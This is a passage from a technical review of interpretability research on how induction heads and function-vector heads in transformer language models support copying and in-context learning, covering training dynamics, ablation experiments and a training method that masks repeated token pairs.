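Another solution is to choose heads by the strict definition and then test what else they do. Saanum and colleagues did this, as did Olsson and colleagues in their month-and-fruit example. The broad claim would be supported if heads that copy random tokens were also necessary for abstractive tasks. Evidence about heads chosen by the relation index would not support it, because those heads may not be induction heads in the original sense. The same applies to function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shown in the prompt.

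### Recall without attention heads

Fixed-state models have counterparts to both heads in the induction circuit. In linear attention, the short convolution that Boesch and Wee tested does the job of the previous-token head, and reading the state with a query does the job of the induction head.

An induction head compares the current token with a separate record of each earlier position, whereas a linear-attention layer has already added all its key-value pairs together by the time the query arrives.

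Larger patterns seem harder for these models. Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks called probes to read information from the internal representations of ten types of model. All ten represented the frequency of individual tokens fairly well, but transformers were clearly better at representing how often a token had followed the last one or two tokens. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

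The same researchers also tested whether n-gram heads could make up the difference on their artificial languages. They measured the distance between each model's predicted probabilities and the true ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). RetNet, like GLA, is a form of linear attention.

| Model | No added heads | Matching one token | Matching one and two tokens | Matching one, two and three tokens |
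|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 0.624 | 0.302 | 0.211 | 0.207 |
| RetNet | 0.392 | 0.310 | 0.229 | 0.217 |
| Transformer | 0.203 | – | – | – |

With all three heads, both models came close to the transformer. Matching a single token was not enough for either model, so the basic induction pattern accounts for only part of the transformer's advantage on this task. The added heads read directly from the matching positions in the earlier text, so the improvement doesn't mean the models learned to do the lookup within their fixed state.

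## Observations of training: when copying and in-context learning appear

The weights of a finished model can show how a head copies, but not how much the model gains from it. To study that gain, Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of 34 transformers during training. For each snapshot, they measured how much the model benefited from context and identified which heads had become induction heads. The models ranged from one-layer networks without feed-forward layers to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In the smaller models, they also switched off attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. They make six arguments that induction heads supply most of the benefit of context.

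### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues' first argument is that induction heads and the benefit of context appear together. Early in training, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats. It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply over the same period, which Olsson and colleagues call the *phase change*. They place it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and at 1 to 3 billion for the small models. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference formed during this period.

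The change is visible in the ordinary loss curve as a small bump, where loss falls more steeply than just before or after. Few changes in a model's abilities are large enough to show up in an average over all tokens. One-layer models had neither the bump nor induction heads, and never benefited much from context.

The researchers compared losses before and after the phase change on the opening of the first Harry Potter book to see which predictions had changed. Most of the changes involved repeated tokens. The model became much better at predicting "leys" at the end of "The Dursleys", which had appeared earlier. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". One would expect both effects if the model had just learned to copy, although this is only one passage.

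The timing is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. The large models have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, so it is hard to tell how closely the changes coincide. All the models trained on a given dataset also saw the same text in the same order, so they are not independent tests. Small models trained on a second dataset, made up of books, showed the same pattern, though.

A more serious problem is that the two changes may share a cause. An induction head depends on information that an earlier layer has written to the residual stream. If models learn to combine layers in general during the phase change, other circuits may form at the same time and account for much of the benefit. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

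### Letting a single layer copy

For their second argument, the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An ordinary one-layer model can't match on the previous token, so the modified models mix each key with the one before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the new key for "Rice" in "Tim Rice" is almost the same as the old key for "Tim", so a later "Tim" can attend to "Rice" without relying on another layer.

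One-layer models with these *smeared keys* went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because the researchers intervened and the benefit of context moved as predicted. But a head could also use the information smeared keys give it about the previous token for things other than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large benefit from context, which allows for other mechanisms in larger models.

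### Switching off heads in small models

Their third and strongest argument comes from ablation. They ran each small model once and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values, so that removing the head didn't change where later heads attended. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. The result is easy to interpret because the logits in these models are close to a sum of separate contributions from the heads.

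Feed-forward layers make ablation harder to interpret. Removing a head can disrupt a later layer that made little use of its output, and a layer that uses two heads may still work well without one of them. In the six-layer model with feed-forward layers, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite of the usual effect. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their large models because the computation required grows faster than model size. Other researchers have since ablated heads in larger models.

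Removing one head at a time can also make induction heads look less important than they are. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model that developed several of them. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others compensated. When the strongest head was the only one left on in the second layer, the model still got 98% of answers right.

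### From small models to large ones

The other three arguments are about whether the same explanation holds for large models. One is that heads that copy random tokens can also do other things, such as matching months and fruits or helping with translation. The translation head had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. These few selected heads show that induction heads can do more than copy, but they don't show how much of the benefit of context comes from such heads.

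Another argument is that an induction head's mechanism should help more at later positions, where a longer context gives it more examples to draw on. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a test of the mechanism in two-layer models. His group replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule that attends to whatever followed the current token earlier, or to the first token if the current one had not appeared before. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss increase caused by removing the head, and matching two tokens recovered another 10%. Simple copying therefore accounts for most of these heads' effect in a very small model.

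The last argument is an extrapolation from small models to large ones. The curves for the benefit of context, the prefix-matching scores and the loss look much the same in both, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is also the same. But a large model has many more heads and could form circuits that would not fit in a small one.

Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models as strong and causal. For small models with feed-forward layers, they rate the evidence as strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and medium that they account for most of it. For large models, they rate the evidence that induction heads account for most of it as medium and correlational. They also consider the claim better supported at the time of the phase change than at the end of training, because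 other mechanisms could take over while the in-context learning score stays the same.

### What the score measures

After the phase change, the benefit of context was nearly the same across model sizes, from a two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters, and measuring it at positions other than 50 and 500 made little difference. The large models predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage arose within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out because it starts at the 50th.

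Repeated text can also dominate the score. Exact repeated pairs are so common in the Pile that an average reduction in loss of about 1.3 nats on each would match the whole effect. The reduction needed may be somewhat larger, because some pairs have already repeated by the 50th token. A model could therefore get a normal score by copying, even if it couldn't do a task whose answer isn't in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues later tested this possibility by training models with less incentive to copy.

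The score can improve when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads increased the benefit of context. They attribute this to the damaged models no longer being able to predict some tokens in the ordinary way, so context could help more.

### Training data that favour the use of context

Whether a model learns to use its context depends on its training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained models on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth character to label. Each character had the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise it (*in-weights learning*). In some sequences, the model could also find the label next to an earlier example of the same character.

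The test for in-context learning used two characters that the model had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random. This is extractive few-shot learning, because the correct label is always in the prompt.

Models learned to use the context when the data were *bursty*, meaning that characters tended to repeat within a sequence. They also needed many different characters. As the number rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, in-context learning improved and memorisation got worse. Giving each character several possible labels or many different drawings also helped in-context learning. Language has similar properties, because a rare name tends to occur several times in one document and a word's meaning depends on its context.

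Most of these changes improved one kind of learning at the expense of the other. Models could do both when some characters were much more common than others, following a *Zipf distribution*, in which the frequency of the item at rank *x* is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ = 1, roughly the value for many natural languages, models memorised the common characters and read the labels of new ones from the context. When trained on the same data, recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, did not learn to use the context.

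### Predicting when induction heads form

Chan and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for particular heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked prefix-matching scores in models trained on web text. They found that the number of training tokens a model has seen when induction heads begin to form is approximately

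$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where *B* is the number of sequences in each training update and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates, when *B* is 16. When *B* is 512, it gives about 407 million tokens but only 780 updates. Predictions and observations had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

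The formula doesn't seem to fit Olsson and colleagues' small models. These models had a context of 8,192 tokens and used about a million tokens per update. For those values, the formula predicts that the change starts at just under 0.4 billion tokens, well before the reported 1 to 3 billion. The learning rate was still warming up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the change. The models' context was also longer than those used to fit the formula.

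Repetition in the text affected whether induction heads formed and how strong they became, but had no significant effect on when. To study this more precisely, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text and controlled two quantities. The frequency, *f*, is how often a token that has already appeared comes up again. The reliability, *r*, is how often the same token then follows it. Induction heads formed above a boundary of roughly

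$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}$$

The same token has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are such repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. Reliability matters more than frequency, presumably because copying from unreliable repeats produces too many errors.

Ordinary text may be fairly close to this boundary. Zucchet and colleagues' counts of repeated tokens and pairs imply a reliability of about 24% for most of their text, and the boundary is 21%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different vocabularies and context lengths. Near the boundary, other properties of the data also mattered. In one set of experiments (*f* = 0.1, *r* = 0.3), induction heads formed only when the data had both a Zipf distribution and groups of tokens that behaved alike, as nouns do.

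Induction heads appeared after fewer updates when sequences were longer, whereas Muşat and colleagues proved that the time needed to learn their synthetic task grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study of synthetic recall. In such tasks, a longer sequence mainly makes the right item harder to find, but in real text it also provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs.

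Models that form induction heads earlier don't necessarily end up better. With 1,024-token sequences, batches of 64 gave the lowest final loss, although larger batches produced induction heads after fewer updates.

### Why the change is sudden

In real text, it is hard to tell what a model was doing before the phase change. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, used a task in which every reasonable strategy is known. Each training sequence came from its own *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. If *k* is the number of symbols, the best estimate that symbol *j* will follow symbol *i* is

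$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $N_i$ is how often *i* has already been followed by something and $c_{ij}$ is how often that was *j*. With three symbols, if "2" has been followed three times by "1" and once by "2", the estimate for "1" is 4/7. An induction head that attends equally to everything that followed "2" can come close to this.

Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next symbol in stages. At first, they gave every symbol the same probability. Then they based their predictions on how common each symbol was in the sequence, ignoring the current one. After a long plateau, they switched quickly to the correct solution as an induction head formed. One-layer models never made this switch.

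The intermediate strategy seems to have slowed the models' learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on data where counting single symbols didn't help, the models found the correct solution much sooner, even when tested on the original kind of data. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this set-up assumes unlimited training data, so the stages might look different when sequences repeat.

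Singh and colleagues' 2024 experiments explain how a plateau can end so abruptly. Their model received two labelled characters and had to label a third, with labels assigned at random in every sequence. For a long time, it only guessed between the two labels shown. Then its accuracy rose quickly from 50% to nearly 100%.

To find out what the model had been missing, Singh and colleagues held parts of its computation at their correct values from the start of training, a method they call *clamping*. They found that the model has to learn three parts of the induction circuit: recording previous tokens, matching and copying.

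When the researchers supplied two of the circuit's three parts, the model learned the third fairly smoothly. Otherwise, the loss still had a plateau followed by a drop. The circuit's output is like a product of three numbers. If each is 0.1, doubling one raises the product only from 0.001 to 0.002. Improving any one part therefore helps little until the others are in place, after which training progresses quickly.

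Training on more characters delayed induction heads by slowing down matching, while training on more labels delayed them by slowing down copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models in the same way.

A sudden change in the loss can therefore come from several parts that develop gradually. This makes a shared cause for the phase change more plausible, because other circuits could also use a record of the previous token.

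### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, continued similar runs for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. It faded even though every training sequence contained examples of the character to be labelled, so the model could always have found the answer from the context.

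In-context learning faded in models of every depth tested, and also when token representations from language models replaced the images. More characters and a moderate Zipf distribution delayed the decline. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent it for as long as training ran.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that in-context learning in a two-layer model gave way to a mixed strategy, not to pure memorisation as researchers had first thought. Suppose that character X has always had the label 24 in training and character Y the label 25. If a prompt swaps the labels and then asks about X, a model that relies on the examples answers 25. The model did this at first, but later it answered 24, because it had memorised the label and no longer used the pairing in the prompt.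 It still needed 24 to appear somewhere in the prompt, and did barely better than chance without it. The researchers call this strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

The second-layer heads that had served as induction heads hardly changed during the switch, and still attended to a label and copied it. The change was in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. A head can therefore keep copying from the context after the model has stopped learning from the examples there.

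The two strategies also helped each other. Models learned slowly from data that allowed only in-context learning, but quickly when given second-layer weights from a model that had ended up with the mixed strategy. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning lasted when one of the examples was identical to the image to be labelled, instead of another drawing of the same character.

Neither study tested for fading in large language models. Rare words delayed fading in the small models, and text contains many of them. A repeated name also usually matches its earlier mention exactly. Simple copying may therefore be less likely to fade in language models than in these experiments, but the results provide less evidence about tasks where the examples only resemble the question.

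## Experiments that switch off heads in trained models

After Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in small models, other researchers removed heads from models with billions of parameters and measured few-shot accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that models did far worse without their strongest induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from larger models barely reduced few-shot accuracy, as long as the function-vector heads stayed in place.

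### Removing induction heads from two large models

Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and disabled the top 1% or 3%. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 10 or 31 of 1,024 heads. They used *mean ablation*, which replaces a head's output with its average over other text, here 500 samples of ordinary English. Later layers still receive a typical output from the head, but it contains nothing specific to the prompt. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

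In the main tasks, the model had to label short sequences "Foo" or "Bar" after seeing labelled examples. In the repetition task, `X H X H` is Foo and `Z E W F` is Bar. The recursion task used patterns like `V D D D`, and the centre-embedding task used patterns like `X B V B X`. Another task used pairs of words. A fruit and an animal ("grape shark") might be Foo, while a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier") might be Bar. A prompt that asked about "mango shark" never included "mango monkey", so the model couldn't copy the label from another pair with the same fruit.

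The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent with ten examples. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | All heads | Without 1% induction | Without 1% random | Without 3% induction | Without 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Fruit–animal pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

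Removing ten heads lowered accuracy by up to 31.6 percentage points. Accuracy on the word pairs fell less, but it had started close to 100%. With only five examples, it fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. InternLM2-20B's accuracy dropped less, by at most 18.2 points with 1% of heads removed. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, on the same kind of task, removing one induction head from Llama-3.1-8B made little difference, while removing more than three effectively stopped the model from detecting the patterns.

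Crosbie and Shutova also tested language classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, removing induction heads equal to 1% of all heads cut this improvement by 63.8% on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, while removing as many random heads cut it by 11.8%. On film reviews, removing the induction heads cut the improvement by 113%, so accuracy was slightly lower with the examples than without them. These percentages can exaggerate the effect if the examples had helped only a little. But the researchers also ran the tasks with the usual labels replaced by "Foo" and "Bar", which the model can only interpret from the examples. There, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy itself by around 20% on all three tasks where the model had beaten chance.

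In a more precise test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked part of their attention. On the sequence tasks, no token could attend to any token that had followed an earlier token of the same category. In most settings, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads in Llama-3-8B, and more damage than removing them in InternLM2-20B. They conclude that the heads depend on the induction pattern. But the model answers after a colon, and every label in the prompt also follows a colon, so the block hides all the labels from these heads. This would disrupt any head that reads the labels, whether or not that head works by induction.

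### Function vectors

Other heads do read the example answers. Todd and colleagues looked for heads that carry information about the task itself, using a method called *activation patching*, which inserts part of the model's computation on one prompt into its computation on another. For antonyms, it works like this:

1. Give the model many prompts such as "hot: cold, up: down, big:" and record each head's average output at the last token.
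2. Shuffle the example answers, as in "hot: down, up: cold, big:", so that the examples no longer show a consistent rule.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of "small" rises.

If $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, *y* the right answer and $\bar{a}$ the average output of head *a*, the head's score is

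$$P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

averaged over many prompts and tasks. The heads with the highest scores are the function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues took the top ten of GPT-J's 448 heads and added up their average outputs for a task, which gives a single list of numbers called a *function vector*.

Adding this vector to the last token's representation, about a third of the way through the network, made GPT-J do the task without examples. On questions it could answer when given proper examples, its accuracy without them rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When asked to complete "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Copying can't explain these results, because the vector is an average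 over prompts with many different answers and the new prompt contains no answer to copy.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found something similar without selecting heads. Their prompts had the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". They took the whole representation of the last arrow at a middle layer and inserted it at the same layer while the model read only "Corn →". The model kept 80% to 90% of its normal few-shot accuracy on 18 simple tasks, compared with 10% to 20% when it had neither examples nor an inserted vector. The vector could also override the examples in a prompt. When the examples picked the last item of a list but the vector came from a task that picks the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

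Both groups used simple tasks, and Hendel and colleagues' answers were all one token long. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the two methods extract similar information, but function vectors did not work without examples in its experiments on Google's Gemma 3 models.

### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head in 12 models an induction score and a function-vector score. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families and had 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores.

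This correlation is a problem for an ordinary ablation. Anyone who removes enough heads from the top of the induction ranking will also remove some function-vector heads, and may blame the wrong kind for the damage. Yin and Steinhardt's solution was *ablation with exclusion*. To remove 10% of the 1,024 heads in the largest Pythia model, the procedure is:

1. Rank all the heads by induction score, and separately by function-vector score.
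2. Protect the top 2% of the function-vector ranking, about 20 heads.
3. Go down the induction ranking, skipping the protected heads, until about 102 heads have been chosen.
4. Replace the output of each chosen head with its average over few-shot prompts, and measure accuracy.
5. Do the reverse, removing the top function-vector heads while protecting the top 2% of induction heads.
6. Compare both results with the removal of 102 random heads.

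They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt, and used a separate set of tasks to score the heads. The 19 tasks include translating from English to German, naming a person's occupation and choosing the first of five words.

Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But when the ablation spared heads that were also function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The difference between the effects of removing function-vector heads and removing induction heads grew with model size, and the effects were similar in the 70-million-parameter model.

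The function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed still had fairly high induction scores, but this can't explain the harm from removing them, because removing heads with even higher induction scores did little harm. A better objection is that the function-vector ranking suits the test better. The function-vector score measures how much a head improves answers to few-shot prompts, while the induction score only measures attention to random tokens. Heads with high function-vector scores should therefore matter more for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. This makes the comparison with random heads more informative, and induction heads mattered no more than random ones.

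#### Token loss at different positions

The token-loss difference gave nearly the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models got larger.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests on a new transformer with 3 billion parameters and found the same contrast. They also measured the loss at each position after removing 9% of the heads. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text and the effect then largely levelled off, whereas the effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position.

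The token-loss difference compares a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, so it doesn't change if removing heads raises both losses equally. It therefore misses much of what function-vector heads do. In Kapl and colleagues' standard transformer, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text.

The researchers also trained one variant that started with four layers and duplicated some of them during training, and another that ran the same block of layers twice. In both variants, removing many induction heads reduced few-shot performance more than it did in the standard model, but function-vector heads still mattered most.

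### Reconciling the two results

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work credited induction heads with few-shot learning: it used the token-loss difference, ignored the correlation between the two kinds of head, and often studied small models. The first and third reasons apply to Olsson and colleagues, but not to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters.

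Because the induction and function-vector rankings are correlated, some of the heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed may also have been function-vector heads. But in seven of Yin and Steinhardt's models, the top 2% of the two rankings had no heads in common, so removing the top 1% of induction heads would disable the same heads whether or not the top function-vector heads were spared. Unless the overlap is larger in Llama-3-8B, the correlation can't fully explain why removing ten heads did so much damage.

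The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. To recognise `X H X H`, a model has to detect repeated letters, as induction heads do. The labels are arbitrary and the right one is normally in the prompt, so these are extractive tasks in Şahin and colleagues' sense. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require knowledge from training, and an average over 19 tasks can hide a large drop on a few of them. Running ablation with exclusion on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks and models would show how much each explanation contributes.

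It would also test whether Yin and Steinhardt's result holds for newer and larger models. Their largest model was Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and its function-vector scores were unusually low, so most of their evidence that function-vector heads matter more with scale comes from the older Pythia and GPT-2 families.

### Copying words and copying meanings

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished two kinds of copying in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. *Token induction heads* copy the next token, whatever it is, while *concept induction heads* copy the meaning of a whole word, even if the tokenizer splits it into several tokens.

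To find heads that copy whole words, the researchers used words like "waxwing", which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. The researchers took each head's output just before the word was due to repeat and inserted it into a prompt with no earlier "waxwing". If this made "ax" more likely after a later "w", the head had probably passed on the whole word. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on only the next token. Heads' scores on the two tests were not correlated.

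They then gave four models lists of ten words to repeat, translate, or replace with synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but had no effect on exact copying. Removing token heads ruined the copying of random tokens but did not affect the other tasks. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, evidently because either kind of head can copy them.

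With its top 32 token heads switched off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" to "have caught myself many times borrowing". After the same treatment, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to write the same operation.

Concept heads resemble function-vector heads in some ways, and in each of the two Llama models the same head scored highest for both. But in translation, concept heads seem to determine which word is translated, while function-vector heads determine the target language. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the output of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7B answered with the Chinese for "child". When they moved the output of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian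 one, the model translated the original German word into English.

These results count against the idea that the heads that copy random tokens are also responsible for abstractive tasks. Three of the four models could still translate without token heads. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear, and when all the words were single tokens, token heads may have helped with meaning too. Concept heads fit Olsson and colleagues' looser description of induction, since they find an earlier item and promote something with the same meaning, but they are mostly not the heads that the random-token test identifies.

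### Recalling a list in order

Induction heads should matter most for exact, ordered copying. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested this in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and ended with a list for the model to copy. They measured how often the model followed a letter with the one that came next in the list. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B learned the task, but Mistral and Gemma did not learn it reliably.

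| Model | All heads | Without 50 induction | Without 50 random | Without 100 induction | Without 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Removing 50 induction heads clearly hurt the models more than removing 50 random heads. Removing 100 random heads was enough to make three of the four models do badly, so the damage at that level is no longer specific to induction. The results are also noisy because each condition used only 50 prompts.

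In another experiment, the models read 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word from the middle of the list. Gemma-2-9B gave the word that had followed it in the list a probability of 7.1%. Switching off 100 induction heads lowered this to 0.2%, but switching off 100 random heads also lowered it, to 0.5%. In the other models, switching off random heads generally made the right word more likely. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally hinder this kind of recall.

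Their method of finding induction heads may also have been imprecise. Llama-3.1-8B's heads scored 0.34 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, while Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored at least 0.3. If most heads score about the same, ranking them by score does not reliably identify the ones that do induction.

### Backup heads and the limits of ablation

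If accuracy on a task drops sharply when certain heads are switched off, but much less when random heads are, the trained model probably relies on those heads for that task. A small drop is harder to interpret because other heads may compensate, as they did in Singh and colleagues' two-layer model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that switching off one attention layer while a model recalls facts increases another layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B and other models, although the compensation is only partial.

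Backup heads could therefore make induction heads look less important in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments than they are in the intact model. But Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of all heads, starting with those that scored highest on induction, so this would have removed most backups that also work by induction. Any remaining backups would have to be the protected function-vector heads or heads that score low on induction.

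The choice of replacement output also matters. Yin and Steinhardt used each head's average output over few-shot prompts, which preserves anything those prompts share, such as a signal that a short answer comes next. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over ordinary text, which removes that shared information too. This probably isn't the main reason their results differ, since Yin and Steinhardt's findings held when they used zeros or another head's output instead.

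Ablating heads in a trained model cannot show how the model learned to work as it does. A model might need induction heads to develop function-vector heads but stop using the induction heads afterwards. Removing them after training would then do no harm, even though training without them would have produced a much worse model. This is a real possibility, because Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in the Pythia models had high induction scores earlier in training. Testing it requires an experiment that changes how the model is trained.

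## Experiments that change the training signal for copying

In Pythia models, induction heads formed well before function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw many induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training, but saw none change in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it.

However, a head might pass through a copying stage only because copying helps predict ordinary text so early in training and so often. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to make copying less useful and see whether few-shot learning still develops.

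### Masking repeated pairs

Şahin and colleagues did this with a training method they call HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss leaves out every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If $x_t$ is the token at position *t*, the masked positions are

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, t : (x_{t-1}, x_t) = (x_{i-1}, x_i) \text{ for some } i < t \,\}$$

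and the training loss is the average over the set $\mathcal{U}$ of all other positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

When "Tim Rice" appears a second time, "Rice" doesn't count toward the training loss because it follows "Tim" again, so training doesn't reward the model for copying it. "Tim" usually still counts, because it follows a different token than before.

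The main experiment compares a model trained this way with an ordinary one. Both have 1 billion parameters and were trained on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile with the same settings. The rule masked 13.2 billion of those tokens, or 31.7%.

More direct methods had failed. When the researchers penalised attention to the token that induction would predict, the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position and continued copying. When they reset the weights of any head that became an induction head, a smaller model developed three times as many induction heads as usual.

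Masking worked much better. The test was to predict the last token of a random 25-token sequence on its second appearance. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model got 93.7% right and the masked model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens masked at random, got 93.5%, so reduced training signal alone can't explain the difference. The masked model later recovered some of this ability, reaching about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy by the end of training.

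In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the masked model. Among the ten heads with the highest scores in each model, six in the masked model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. The masked model was also correspondingly worse at extractive tasks. For example, it was 17.1% accurate at choosing the first of five words, while the ordinary model was 95.6% accurate.

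### Tasks that copying can't solve

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. On average, the masked model got 19.5% right and the ordinary model 20.6%. In a second version of the test, where none of the examples had the same answer as the question, the masked model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Ordinary, usual examples | Masked, usual examples | Ordinary, answer excluded | Masked, answer excluded |
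|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, such as capitalising a word | 8 | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings | 4 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts, such as capital cities | 11 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English | 8 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering questions about passages | 3 | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All | 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

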